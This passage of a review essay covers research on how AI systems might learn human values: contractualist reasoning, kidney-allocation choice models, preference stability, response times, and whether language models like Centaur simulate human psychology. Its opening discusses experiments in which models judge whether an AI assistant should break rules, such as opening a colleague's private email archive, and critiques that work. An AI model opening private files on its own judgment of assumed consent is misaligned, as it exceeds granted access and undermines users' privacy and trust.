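To test the general idea, Levine and colleagues gave four language models 240 stories in which an AI agent could break a rule. One prompt told the models to apply the obvious rules, another to simulate a negotiation, and a third to choose between these methods according to the stakes and how unusual the case was. A fourth just asked for an answer. In the 120 hard stories, breaking the rule would benefit everyone, including the person the rule protected. For example, an AI assistant could rescue a project by opening the private email archive of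 a team member nobody can reach. Rescuing it would bring the team a $1.2 million bonus pool and two years of secure work. In the 120 easy stories, breaking the rule would help one person slightly and do much more harm.

The models tested were o3, o4-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All the prompts worked almost perfectly on the easy stories. On the hard ones, asking the models to apply rules worked badly, while asking them to simulate a negotiation worked almost perfectly but used the most text and so cost the most. Letting the models choose a method gave results in between. The smallest model, o4-mini, gained the most from having the choice.

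The experiment shows that prompts can steer a model towards one kind of reasoning, but it provides little evidence about whether the resulting decisions are good. The researchers set the correct answers themselves, based on mutual benefit, so breaking the rule was correct in every hard story. The negotiation prompt also instructed the models to treat whatever the bargainers decided as the moral answer. Any model that could follow the instructions was therefore almost certain to score highly. Many of the people who wanted Hank to turn the stranger away would probably also want the assistant to leave Chloe's archive alone.

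Two of the theory's methods seem to conflict in Chloe's case. The imagined bargain favours opening the archive, while universalisation favours leaving it closed. The models were prompted to assume that their decision would not necessarily set a precedent. But if every AI assistant felt free to open private files whenever it concluded that the owner would agree, some would misjudge the owner, and nobody could rely on a file staying private. A company would also struggle to tell an assistant that had thought carefully about Chloe's wishes from one that had invented her consent to finish its task.

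### Whose agreement counts

Mullen and Bauman (2026), in *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism*, doubt that people are good at simulating agreements. Negotiators overestimate how fair their own position is and how much others will agree with it, and they can misunderstand the other side even after talking to them. People also care about how others reach a decision, and a fair procedure can lead them to accept an outcome they would otherwise reject. An imagined negotiation gives the absent neighbour no say, so he could reasonably resent a deal that he would have accepted if Hank had asked him.

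The theory may also cover too little. Mullen and Bauman point out that it leaves out concerns about loyalty and purity, and the warehouse worker's loyalty to her colleague does not look much like an agreement with everyone affected. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) argues that computing capacity alone does not determine which moral process people use. Two-thirds of Trujillo's participants never switched, which fits this claim. Chandra and Kleiman-Weiner, in *Contractualist moral cognition needs a legalese-of-thought*, argue that the theory needs a formal account of how the mind represents a contract, and suggest something like a computer program that can handle uncertainty.

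A more serious worry is that people's moral judgments may favour whoever has more bargaining power. Le Pargneux describes experiments with 12 scenarios in which one of two people has to do something unpleasant for both to benefit, such as letting a colleague get out of a shared taxi first. Participants' moral judgments consistently favoured the more powerful person, who had less at stake in the deal or better alternatives to it. An AI that learned from such judgments would tend to favour that person too.

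Contractualist philosophers disagree about whether bargaining power should affect what people agree to. Suppose two workers must divide the night shifts, and one of them cannot afford to lose her job. For David Gauthier, what each person brings to the bargain affects the result, so she might end up with most of the nights. John Rawls imagined people choosing principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would turn out to be. They would then have a reason to protect whichever worker was worse off. Data about how people judge such cases can show which view they lean towards, but designers would still have to decide which one an AI should follow.

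### Inferring values from other values

To imagine what Hank's neighbour would accept, a person has to know how the neighbour would feel about a blue house, and he has probably never had reason to show it. This is an instance of what de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls the value generalisation problem, which is that people care about far more than their behaviour can reveal. For example, de Font-Reaulx is confident that the French president's cousin would not want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, although he has never seen how the cousin behaves around scorpions.

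His explanation of this confidence is also his proposal for AI:

1. People value many things because they expect those things to affect something they value more basically, such as their health.
2. Anyone who knows a person's basic values and beliefs can therefore work out how that person would value something new.
3. A learner that represents these connections can infer values from other values as well as from behaviour, even for events that have never happened, such as a new kind of catastrophe.

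In symbols,

V(o) = r(o) + sum over other outcomes x of Impact(o, x)

Here V(o) is how much the person values an outcome o, r(o) is its value in itself, and Impact(o, x) is how much o changes the expected value of x, according to the person's own beliefs. In his example, Miriam gets a flu vaccination. If she values having the flu at −20 and thinks the vaccination will cut her risk from 10% to 4%, its impact is 20 × 0.06 = 1.2. If her dislike of needles makes r(o) −0.5, the vaccination is worth 0.7 to her. If she found out that she was already immune, it would be worth −0.5, but a learner that treated vaccination as rewarding in itself would still book one for her.

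A learner can also infer a person's desires from her actions. It can infer that Miriam does not want the flu because she got vaccinated, and therefore that she would rather not share an office with someone who has it.

De Font-Reaulx blames the neglect of this idea on utility functions, which record how much Miriam values a vaccination but not why. This criticism only partly applies to inverse reinforcement learning, which can assign a reward to staying healthy and none to the vaccination if its model of the world includes the flu. The harder problem is that Miriam's vaccination, like the charity donor's gifts, does not reveal her reasons. She may value her health for itself, value the vaccination for itself, or have got it only because her employer insisted. Value-to-value inference helps once a learner has some of a person's basic values right, but any mistake about those values would carry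 over to the values inferred from them.

De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI should do when a person's value rests on a false belief, for example whether it should help someone smoke if they value smoking only because they think it is harmless.

Some moral judgments do not follow from expected effects. John's hook would harm nothing that the participants cared about, so a learner that worked only from effects would predict that they would approve whether or not the other fishermen were interested. To predict the drop in approval from 76% to 44%, it would have to add a value for following rules that everyone could share, and take into account how many people wanted the hook, even though none of the others ever used it.

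### Norms that depend on the past and on what might have happened

In *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) argue that inverse reinforcement learning alone cannot express some norms. Their example is abstract, but the same problem arises for a delivery robot in a corridor between an office and a storeroom. The robot must go on to the storeroom if it came from the office, and back to the office if it came from the storeroom.

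A standard reward function scores the robot's position, its next move and where that move takes it. A standard theorem shows that, for any such function, the robot can do as well as possible by always making the same choice in the same position. In the corridor, at least one of the two fixed choices, always turning towards the storeroom or always turning towards the office, must therefore score at least as well as alternating. The function could make the two turns equally good, but it could not require the robot to alternate.

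Engineers could solve this by including the previous room in the description of the robot's position. Arnold and colleagues reply that covering every conceivable norm would require the robot's entire history. The robot would then never be in the same situation twice, so it could not apply anything it had learned. Engineers could instead include only the morally relevant history, but inverse reinforcement learning does not determine which parts are relevant.

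The objection is sound for a learner that is given only the present situation. It is weaker for the reward models used to train language models, which can score an answer based on the whole conversation, including a promise made at the beginning. But such a model still has to learn that promises matter, and that a promise stops mattering once the person it was made to has released the speaker from it.

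Judging an act also involves asking what the person would have done in other circumstances. Arnold and colleagues describe a shop where a trinket costs $30 and is worth $60 to the customer, and a thief who gets caught pays a $100 penalty. With a 10% risk of getting caught, stealing is worth $50 on average (60 − 10) and buying is worth $30 (60 − 30). A learner that watched customers who cared only about their own gain would learn to steal.

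Learning from well-behaved customers would not entirely solve the problem. With a 40% risk, stealing is worth only 20, so honest and calculating customers would both pay. An AI system could not tell from their purchases which of them would steal if the security cameras broke.

The same norm can also lead to different behaviour. When a patient is in pain, one person might call a nurse while another holds the patient's hand. Both are trying to help, but a learner that saw only their movements might infer that they wanted different things. Arnold and colleagues therefore want AI systems to represent intentions and reasons explicitly, so that people can ask a system why it acted and correct it if the reason was bad.

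They propose a hybrid system that stores norms as logical statements and pursues rewards only in ways that satisfy those norms as far as possible. In their demonstration, a robot on a small grid can reach either of two goals. Given a norm against entering one, it learns to go to the other, even though the forbidden goal is nearer and may carry a higher reward. Logical statements can also express timing, such as "after leaving the office, go through the corridor and then to the storeroom". The system could learn norms from instructions in ordinary language or from examples of people following them.

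A norm that always outranks reward allows no exceptions unless someone writes them in. A system with a norm against altering other people's property would refuse to paint a neighbour's mailbox for $1 million. Some people would refuse too, while others would paint it and share the money with the neighbour. Both groups would turn down $100 to demolish the neighbour's house, so a learner that saw only such refusals could not distinguish an absolute rule from one that people would break if the owner would likely agree. To tell the two apart, it would have to ask people about an offer that the neighbour would be glad to accept.

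## Attention, shortcuts and limited effort

Suppose a hospital has one donor kidney and two patients who need it. One has waited longer, the other has a child, and a transplant would extend their lives by different amounts. Weighing these factors takes effort. As the previous section described, people sometimes use forms of moral reasoning that take less effort when little is at stake, but they also take shortcuts when a life depends on the answer. A value learner that assumes people weigh every factor may infer values they don't have.

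### How people choose between two patients

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public. Participants imagined helping a hospital committee write its rules, chose between the patients in each of three pairs, and explained their choices.

Half of them used cut-offs or otherwise changed the scale of a feature. For some, a patient either had dependents or did not, and a second child made no difference. Participants also ignored features in three situations:

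- They thought the feature irrelevant, as most did with the hours a patient could work after the transplant.
- The patients differed too little, for example by two years on the waiting list.
- Both patients had passed a cut-off, for example because both had dependents.

When the remaining features favoured different patients, some participants decided by the most important feature and others counted each patient's advantages. In one pair, patient A would gain five more years of life and had one more dependent, while patient B had waited two years longer. One participant gave A three points and B two, and chose A. Another dismissed the two years as a small difference, looked at the years of life, and also chose A. A learner given only these two choices could not distinguish the participants.

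The reasons behind a cut-off also matter. Participants had heard that people on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Several saw waiting time as time spent ill and counted it only once it reached that range. Others cared about waiting time because they thought it fair to serve people in order. If better dialysis let patients live for 20 years, the participants who worried about illness would probably move their cut-off, but those who cared about the queue would have no reason to change anything.

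Interviews can make people's thinking seem tidier than it is. Someone who justifies a choice aloud while imagining she is writing hospital policy may come up with a rule she did not use. When Keswani and colleagues showed participants five descriptions of ways to decide, many said that giving each feature a weight came closest to what they did, but they could not say what the weights were. Some also confused how they had decided with how they thought a hospital should decide. It is therefore useful to check whether rules like these also fit choices people made without explaining them.

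### Editing each feature, then adding up

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built a model that learns such rules from a person's choices. It works in two stages:

1. An editing rule turns each feature of each patient into a number of points. The learner works out these rules from the person's choices. A rule can give the same points for one dependent as for three, give less for each extra year of life, or give nothing at all for hours of work. The only restriction is that more of a feature must always help a patient or always hurt.
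2. A fixed rule adds up each patient's points and applies the noisy-choice rule to the two totals.

An ordinary linear model has the same second stage, but gives every extra dependent the same number of points.

Suppose a woman gives 2 points to any patient with dependents and 0 to a patient without. She sees equal numbers of three kinds of comparison, in which the patients differ only in their dependents. The linear model that best fits her answers gives about 0.9 points per dependent:

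| Comparison | How often she picks the patient with more dependents | Linear model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| One dependent against none | 88% | 71% |
| Two against none | 88% | 86% |
| Two against one | 50% | 71% |

The linear model underestimates how much the first dependent matters to her and gives weight to the second, who doesn't affect her choice. This can give the kidney to the wrong patient. Suppose she also gives 0.1 points for each extra year of life, and the model has learned this correctly. One patient has two dependents and would gain 10 years, and another has one dependent and would gain 15. She prefers the second patient by 0.5 points, but the model scores the first 0.4 points higher. The error grows outside the range of the data. The model gives a 97% probability that she would choose a patient with five dependents over an otherwise identical patient with one, when she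 would be indifferent.

Cousins and colleagues derive their model from five assumptions, or axioms, about how a person chooses:

- Order does not matter. Listing patient B before patient A leaves the chance of choosing A unchanged.
- Comparisons form chains. The chances of choosing A over B and B over C determine the chance of choosing A over C.
- Every degree of preference occurs. For any patient and any probability between 0 and 1, there is another patient against whom the person would choose the first with that probability. (This is a technical condition.)
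- Features combine separately. The effect of changing a patient's dependents and waiting time together follows from the effects of changing each alone.
- Features combine separately except where a chosen feature sets the context. For example, years of life may count only for patients without dependents.

If the assumptions about order, chains and degrees hold, each patient has a single score, and the difference between two scores determines the choice. If each feature also contributes separately, that score is the sum of the points for each feature. The assumption about context is a weaker alternative, under which one feature can determine which editing rules apply to the others.

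These axioms are weaker than those of classical choice theory, but they still exclude one of the shortcuts from the interviews. Suppose someone gives the kidney to whoever has waited longer, but if the waits differ by two years or less, she chooses whoever would gain more years. Ann has waited 1 year and would gain 12, Ben has waited 3 and would gain 11, and Cal has waited 5 and would gain 10. She picks Ann over Ben and Ben over Cal, but Cal over Ann. These choices form a circle, which no set of scores can produce. An editing rule looks at one patient at a time, so it cannot ignore a feature because the *difference* between two patients is small. Counting advantages can produce circles for the same reason. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes break the axioms, and that a model that doesn't allow this may describe an idealised version of how someone decides.

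### Why the accuracy scores are so close

Cousins and colleagues trained a separate model for each person on 70% of that person's answers and tested it on the rest. They used answers from two earlier kidney studies and from five simulated people whom they had programmed to use shortcuts:

| Model | 15 people, about 383 answers each | 40 people, about 330 answers each | 5 simulated people, 1,000 answers each |
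|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Linear model (logistic regression) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Random forest (many trees combined) | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Small neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |

The two-stage model clearly beats single decision trees, but for real people it is hardly better than the linear model. Its lead is larger for the simulated people, who use the kind of shortcut it was designed to find.

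The linear model may be wrong about what people value even though its scores are similar. In the example with dependents, it gets two of the three probabilities badly wrong, but if it always predicts that the woman will choose the patient with more dependents, it is right in 75% of cases. The correct model is also right in 75%, because no model can do better than chance when she is indifferent. Accuracy measures only whether a model predicted the right patient, and in most comparisons that does not depend on the exact shape of an editing rule.

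The two-stage model can reveal patterns that a linear model misses. For one real participant, P4, it showed that the number of dependents mattered little beyond whether a patient had any, and that years of life counted only for patients without dependents. The linear model missed both patterns, but its accuracy was 76%, compared with 78% for the two-stage model, a difference well within the variation between test runs. A decision tree also showed both patterns, with an accuracy of 70%.

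Nobody asked P4 whether these rules were familiar. Cousins and colleagues say user studies still need to test whether people understand and trust the learned models. This matters if the aim is to give users the human-like reasoning that many say they want. A sharper test of the rules themselves would use comparisons on which the models give different answers, such as one dependent and 15 years against two dependents and 10 years.

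The kidney studies also gave participants a short list of features, but in ordinary life people have to work out which features matter. *Morality is Contextual* (Morlat, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) used language models to extract the relevant features from 300 short stories about acts such as lying, stealing and euthanasia, which 101 people had judged. The system groups stories that people judged similarly, looks for features shared within each group, and learns a weight for each feature. It matched the majority's judgment about 60% of the time, compared with about 30% for language models asked for a judgment directly.

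### Different answers to the same question

The answers from real people came from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether people answer the same moral question the same way on different days. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and features reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise.

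When almost everyone agreed about a pair, individuals gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. On controversial pairs, Boerstler and colleagues report that people changed their answers about 10 to 18% of the time. In the larger of the two studies, 47 of 52 people changed their answer to at least one of the six pairs. The true rate of change may be higher, because the analysis left out 30 other recruits who had answered fewer than half of the questions and may have been less careful.

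Carelessness does not seem to explain the changes. Participants in the larger study were asked to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over their unusual answers. On one controversial pair, they averaged 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they did not. Changes were more common when a model of the person's other choices gave the two patients similar scores (a correlation of 0.43 between the gap in scores and stability), which suggests these were close calls.

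The noisy-choice rule predicts that people's answers will change when the choice is close. Picking patient A 86% of the time is consistent with a constant difference of 1.8 points between the options, plus random error. These results are therefore consistent with models that assume stable values, as long as the models allow for noise. They are a bigger problem for surveys that ask each question once and treat the answer as the person's settled view.

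A real change of mind is a bigger problem. If a woman picks A every day in the first week and B every day in the second, a learner that ignores the dates will model her as indifferent, when she may have held a firm view in both weeks. Four of the 20 people in the kidney interviews changed their opinion about whether a feature mattered while explaining that opinion. One had said that hours of work should not count, then began to use them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. An average of this participant's early and late answers would describe neither view.

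To find out whether people's rules changed between sessions, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a new model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, linear models from different sessions of the same person agreed on 83% of pairs, while models of different people agreed on 78%. When the researchers replaced the answers with those of an imaginary person who always followed one fixed rule, the models agreed on only 89%, because 60 answers are too few to fit a model precisely. Small samples could therefore explain 11 of the 17 percentage points of disagreement between sessions of the same person. Random errors on close calls would also add disagreement, so the remaining 6 points are weak evidence that people's rules changed.

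A learner can reduce the problem by repeating some questions on different days and recording the order of the answers. This is especially important if the system uses each answer to choose its next question, since an early chance answer can skew the questions that follow. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) advises engineers to consider how much people's answers are likely to vary before using such methods.

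### Gaze and the timing of a choice

If people are undecided, the moment they have to answer could affect what they say. Pärnamets, Johansson and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Biasing moral decisions by exploiting the dynamics of eye gaze* by tracking people's eyes. Participants heard a statement such as "Murder is sometimes justifiable" and then saw two answers, "sometimes justifiable" and "never justifiable". The computer had secretly picked one of these at random as the target. It prompted participants to decide as soon as they had looked at the target for at least 750 milliseconds and at the other answer for at least 250, or after three seconds if that had not happened.

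Participants chose the target 58% of the time in one experiment and 55% in another, compared with the 50% expected by chance. None of them noticed the connection with their gaze. Pärnamets and colleagues conclude that moral choices depend partly on where someone is looking when they have to decide.

Newell and Le Pelley (2018) repeated the procedure and found an effect for some perceptual judgments but none for moral ones. *Biasing Moral Decisions Using Eye Movements* (Falandays and Spivey, 2020) reports that Newell and Le Pelley attributed the original result to the main analysis leaving out trials that timed out. A person with a firm view against the target may barely glance at it, so the trial times out. Leaving out such trials removes choices against the target, so the target appears to be chosen more often.

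Excluding trials could explain most of the original effect. According to *Decision-Making in the Human-Machine Interface*, the original analysis excluded 16% of trials. Suppose timing has no influence, so people choose the target in 50 of every 100 trials. Suppose also that they choose it in only a fifth of the 16 excluded trials, roughly the rate Falandays and Spivey later observed. People would then choose the target in about 47 of the remaining 84 trials, or 56%. However, Pärnamets and colleagues reported that their effect remained when they included the excluded trials.

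Falandays and Spivey suspected that Newell and Le Pelley's participants had firmer opinions on the original questions, so they wrote new ones on which students were almost evenly split. Their 56 participants chose the target on 63% of moral questions without the time-outs but 52.3% with them. That small effect was uncertain because it was statistically significant in a simple test but not in one that allowed for differences between people and between questions.

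*The Power of Attention* describes a better method, which controls what people see instead of when they answer. In a preregistered study, 100 participants saw the options one at a time, in sequences copied from the eye movements of other people who had chosen freely. Guiding attention this way changed choices by 1.19%. Gaze and choice therefore seem to be linked mostly because people look at what they already prefer.

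These effects are small for a value learner. Under the noisy-choice rule, a shift from 50% to 52.3% corresponds to a difference of 0.09 points, far less than the 2 points for having dependents in the earlier example. A learner can cancel much of the effect by randomly varying the layout and timing of its questions. The effect would matter more if a company used gaze to choose when to ask millions of undecided people for their consent.

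Attention can cause a larger error when people never look at a feature at all. One participant in the kidney study said of the waiting list, "not even gonna look at that". A model would give waiting time no points for this person, and it would do the same for someone who cared about waiting time but was too tired to read the last line of the description. The tired person would probably want a machine to consider waiting time, since it never gets tired. Eye tracking could show which features someone skipped, but not why. To find out why, the learner could point to the skipped feature and ask whether it changes the person's answer.

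### What response times add

A choice shows which patient someone prefers, but not how strongly. The time they take to choose gives some indication of that strength, because people usually decide faster when one option is clearly better. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that response times often correlate with the differences in value that models infer from choices alone.

The drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology, explains why. Evidence about the two options builds up from zero, moving towards A or B at an average speed v, which is the difference in value between them. Random noise pushes it back and forth along the way. The person chooses A when the evidence reaches a threshold b, and B when it reaches −b. The choices then follow the noisy-choice rule, with 2bv as the difference in score, so the model keeps everything that a standard reward model assumes.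 It also predicts how long a choice takes, for which Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use this formula:

average time = b × tanh(bv) / v

Here tanh is a function that rises from 0 and levels off at 1. (When v is 0, the average time is b².) With b set to 1, and the unit of time chosen so that a tie takes 10 seconds, the model gives:

| Difference in value | Chance of choosing the better patient | Average time |
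|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10 seconds |
| 0.5 | 73% | 9.2 seconds |
| 2 | 98% | 4.8 seconds |
| 3 | 99.8% | 3.3 seconds |

A learner would find it almost impossible to tell a difference of 2 from a difference of 3 using choices alone, since someone would probably pick the same patient 20 times out of 20 in either case, but the decision times are clearly different. When b is 1, the learner can recover v by counting each choice of A as +1 and each choice of B as −1, then dividing the average choice by the average decision time.

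Sawarni and colleagues prove that the error of a linear model trained only on choices grows exponentially with differences in value. Their method, which also uses response times, avoids this exponential growth and did better in simulations and in tests with image preferences. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) extends the approach to other models of how people decide.

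Response times can also help estimate the average preference when many anonymous people contribute answers. Suppose 70% of annotators slightly prefer patient A, by 0.5, and 30% strongly prefer patient B, by 2. The average preference favours B by 0.25, but A wins 52% of the choices. A reward model trained on those choices would favour A, however much data it had. Response times add information about the strength of the preferences, because choices of B take 6.5 seconds on average and choices of A take 9.2. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that a learner can use such times to recover the average preference, even if each person answers only once and nobody records who they are. In real data on choices between smaller, sooner payments and larger, later ones, their method came close to the right average, while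 the standard method's error stopped shrinking as data accumulated.

Echenique and colleagues assume in their main results that everyone has the same threshold. If a cautious woman's threshold is 1.5 and the learner assumes 1, it will infer a difference of 1.3 when the true difference is 2, and her strong preferences will count for less than a hasty person's. Reading time causes a similar problem, because long language model answers take longer to compare, however strongly the reader prefers one. Standard datasets for training language models do not yet record response times, although recording them would cost almost nothing.

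The kidney data fit the basic idea. People in Boerstler's larger study averaged about 7.5 seconds on uncontroversial pairs and 9 to 10 on controversial ones. But when Cousins and colleagues fitted a drift-diffusion model to the same choices and response times, it predicted 88 to 89% of choices, slightly fewer than the linear model. Response times seem more useful for measuring how strong a preference is than for predicting which patient a person will choose, at least when the learner already has hundreds of answers from that person.

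A slow answer can also mean two different things. Someone choosing between two nearly identical patients may take 10 seconds because it hardly matters who gets the kidney. Someone choosing between a parent who would gain 10 years and a childless patient who would gain 20 may take just as long because both claims are strong. The drift-diffusion model represents both cases as a difference of zero between the options. The first person might accept a coin toss, but the second might want to know more about the patients, as several interviewees did. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) describes hesitation as pervasive in kidney dilemmas, yet most studies make people choose. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) instead studies indecision in its own right. A learner that offered "toss a coin" and "I need to know more" as separate answers could tell the two people apart.

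## Whether language models already represent these processes

A value learner that handled every process described so far would need separate parts for learned aversions, skewed recall, pictured scenes, false beliefs, imagined agreements and cut-offs. But some machine-learning researchers would argue that language models may have learned this psychology from human writing, without anyone building those parts by hand.

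People who hold this view can mean any of three things:

- The model predicts people's answers. Given a description of the warehouse, it forecasts how many witnesses will stay silent, and how many will still do so once there is an anonymous reporting line.
- The model contains internal variables that match human processes. Something inside it tracks the worker's fear separately from her loyalty, and its forecast depends on that variable as her choice depends on her fear.
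- Training on human preferences makes the model act on what it knows. When the worker asks for advice, the model uses its knowledge of fear to help her decide.

Good forecasts are evidence only that a model can predict behavior. A model might predict that a warehouse worker will stay silent because workers in similar stories usually do, without representing the worker's fear. A model that understood the fear perfectly could still give the worker bad advice.

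### Predicting choices in psychology experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, trained a language model to predict what people do in psychology experiments. They converted 160 experiments, with 60,092 participants and more than 10 million choices, into text. They then trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to predict each choice from the instructions and everything the participant had done before it. They kept the model's original parameters fixed and trained only added ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. Nature published the work as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025).

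The researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They also tried it on experiments that differed from the training data. One replaced a familiar story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, another added a third option to a game with two, and a third involved logical reasoning, which the training data did not cover at all. Their scores correspond to these typical probabilities for the choice that a person actually made:

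| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar game, new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Familiar game, third option added | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | none available |

Centaur also did well in six further tests, including one on moral decisions, while smaller models and models without the extra training were less consistent. Although Centaur was not trained on response times, its uncertainty accounted for 58% of the variation in how long people took to answer, compared with 38% for the specialised models.

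This is strong evidence for the claim about prediction, at least in laboratory tasks. Some of Centaur's lead probably comes from adapting to each participant, because it reads all of their earlier choices. When the researchers had it predict each choice separately in two of the experiments, it only matched the specialised models. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) adds that psychologists usually fit a specialised model to each individual, whereas this comparison used the same settings for everybody.

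### Does Centaur follow the task?

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, suspected that Centaur relied on patterns in the answers rather than on what the participants were trying to do. They took the four tasks it predicted best and made three altered versions of the text. They deleted the instructions in the first, replaced them with an order to always output the letter J in the second, and deleted everything except the participants' choices in the third.

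Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two of them when it was given only the choices. Liu and Ding conclude that it doesn't really understand instructions and uses superficial cues, such as whether a person tends to repeat or alternate answers.

The order to output J is a weaker test than it looks, because the text still showed participants pressing other keys, so anyone trying to predict their choices would ignore the order. The result with choices alone is harder to dismiss, because a model can't represent how someone weighs two options without information about the options. But Centaur did significantly better with the original text on every task, so it was using some of the content. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute says in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human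 thinking?* that Liu and Ding have shifted the burden of proof without refuting the broader programme.

A model can also predict a person's choices well without being able to simulate their behavior. Suppose a warehouse worker stays silent about 50 thefts, then reports the next 50 after the company opens an anonymous reporting line. A model that always predicts she will repeat her last choice is right about 98 of the 99 thefts after the first. But if the model has to simulate her from the start, using its own predictions in place of her actual choices, the simulated worker never reports a theft.

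Namazova and colleagues ran a similar test. In their game, one option paid off 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the two swapped halfway through. Centaur predicted the choices of simulated players better than Llama did. But when it played the game itself, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs not at all. In a second game, Centaur did not reproduce people's tendency to explore more when they have more turns left. This conflicts with Binz and colleagues' report that Centaur explored about as much as people do in the same game. In a card-sorting test that was not in its training data, Centaur made far more errors than people did and predicted people's behaviour less well than a specialised model did.

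A company that wants to predict what its workers would do under a new reporting system needs this kind of simulation, because it has no record of their choices under it. Centaur's high scores are therefore less useful for new situations than they first appear.

### Changing the meaning of a moral question

Earlier research had found that GPT-3.5's moral ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's across 464 scenarios. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, took 30 of these scenarios and changed a few words, or even a single letter, so that the meaning changed a lot. They then collected ratings from 374 Americans, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur, on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Some results for people and GPT-4o-mini were:

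| Original and reworded act | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.9 → 0.5 | −3.9 → −3.8 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners → rightfully convicted ones | 2.6 → −1.4 | 3.9 → 3.8 |
| Closing the lift before an elderly neighbour gets in → an elderly mosquito | −2.4 → 1.2 | −3.5 → −3.3 |

Centaur's ratings correlated with people's at 0.99 on the original wording but only 0.61 on the new wording. Llama's correlation fell to 0.64, so Centaur's training on ten million human choices had not helped. The new wording changed people's ratings by an average of 2.2 points and Centaur's by 1.25.

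These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may well detect the change from "shame" to "shave". The scenarios are also odd enough that they may have confused some people. Still, the experiment shows that a correlation of 0.99 on familiar scenarios cannot distinguish a model that judges the act from one that has learned which words go with disapproval.

### Evidence from inside the models

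Binz and colleagues also looked for human-like processes inside Centaur, using brain scans of 94 people playing a game designed to separate model-free from model-based evaluation. Centaur's internal activity predicted the players' brain activity better than Llama's did, and much better than a specialised model's. When Centaur played the game, some of its runs looked purely model-free, some purely model-based and some mixed, as people's do.

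Centaur predicted players' brain activity best in the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand they were using to press buttons. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that this may simply reflect how well Centaur predicts choices. The result may therefore not be evidence that Centaur contains both kinds of evaluation. When people in a scanner read sentences instead, Centaur's extra training improved the correlation with brain activity by only 0.007.

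*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito et al., 2026) repeated both kinds of comparison with other language models. Models that had never trained on the game, but could look up a description of it, fit people's choices almost as well as Centaur did, and in some cases the difference was not statistically significant. Models without Centaur's special training could also match the brain scans about as well. The paper calls it an "ascription fallacy" to infer human-like mechanisms from human-like performance.

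A more specific doubt concerns memory. Critics of Centaur point out that it can recall far more digits than people can (O'Grady, 2025). Like the agents built from interviews, it has access to the whole text, so it may lack the limits that make people's recall selective.

A more direct test would be to intervene on the model. Researchers could look for an internal variable that rises with the risk of retaliation, suppress it, and check whether the model then predicts that frightened workers will report, while its prediction for loyal workers stays the same. None of the experiments above does this. Binz and colleagues suggest that future research study Centaur with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into parts that are easier to interpret.

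Researchers used Centaur to improve a model whose steps people can read. In one experiment, participants chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. The researchers gave the transcripts to DeepSeek-R1, another language model, and prompted it to identify the participants' strategy. Its answer was that they picked the product with more positive ratings and used the most reliable expert to break ties. This strategy explained the choices better than the strategies in the original study, but worse than Centaur.

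The researchers then examined choices that Centaur predicted and the rule missed. In these cases, people picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. Replacing the strict rule with a weighted mixture of the two strategies produced a short formula that fitted as well as Centaur did. A language model can therefore help researchers find a process even if the model contains no recognisable copy of that process, because its predictions show which choices their theory doesn't yet explain. The same method might find shortcuts that the models of kidney decisions miss.

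### Seeing the same similarities as people

A model could also share people's concepts without sharing their ways of deciding. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether that makes human values easier to learn. Their idea is that a learner judges a new act by its similarity to acts it already knows about. In a simplified version,

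predicted rating = sum over known acts of (similarity to the new act × rating of the known act)

where the similarities add up to 1. Suppose a learner knows that people rate stealing sweets at 20 out of 100 and returning a lost wallet at 90. It then has to rate keeping the extra change that a cashier handed over by mistake. If it sees the act as 80% like the theft and 20% like returning the wallet, it predicts 34. If it pays more attention to the fact that both the change and the wallet involve someone else's mistake, and reverses those weights, it predicts 76.

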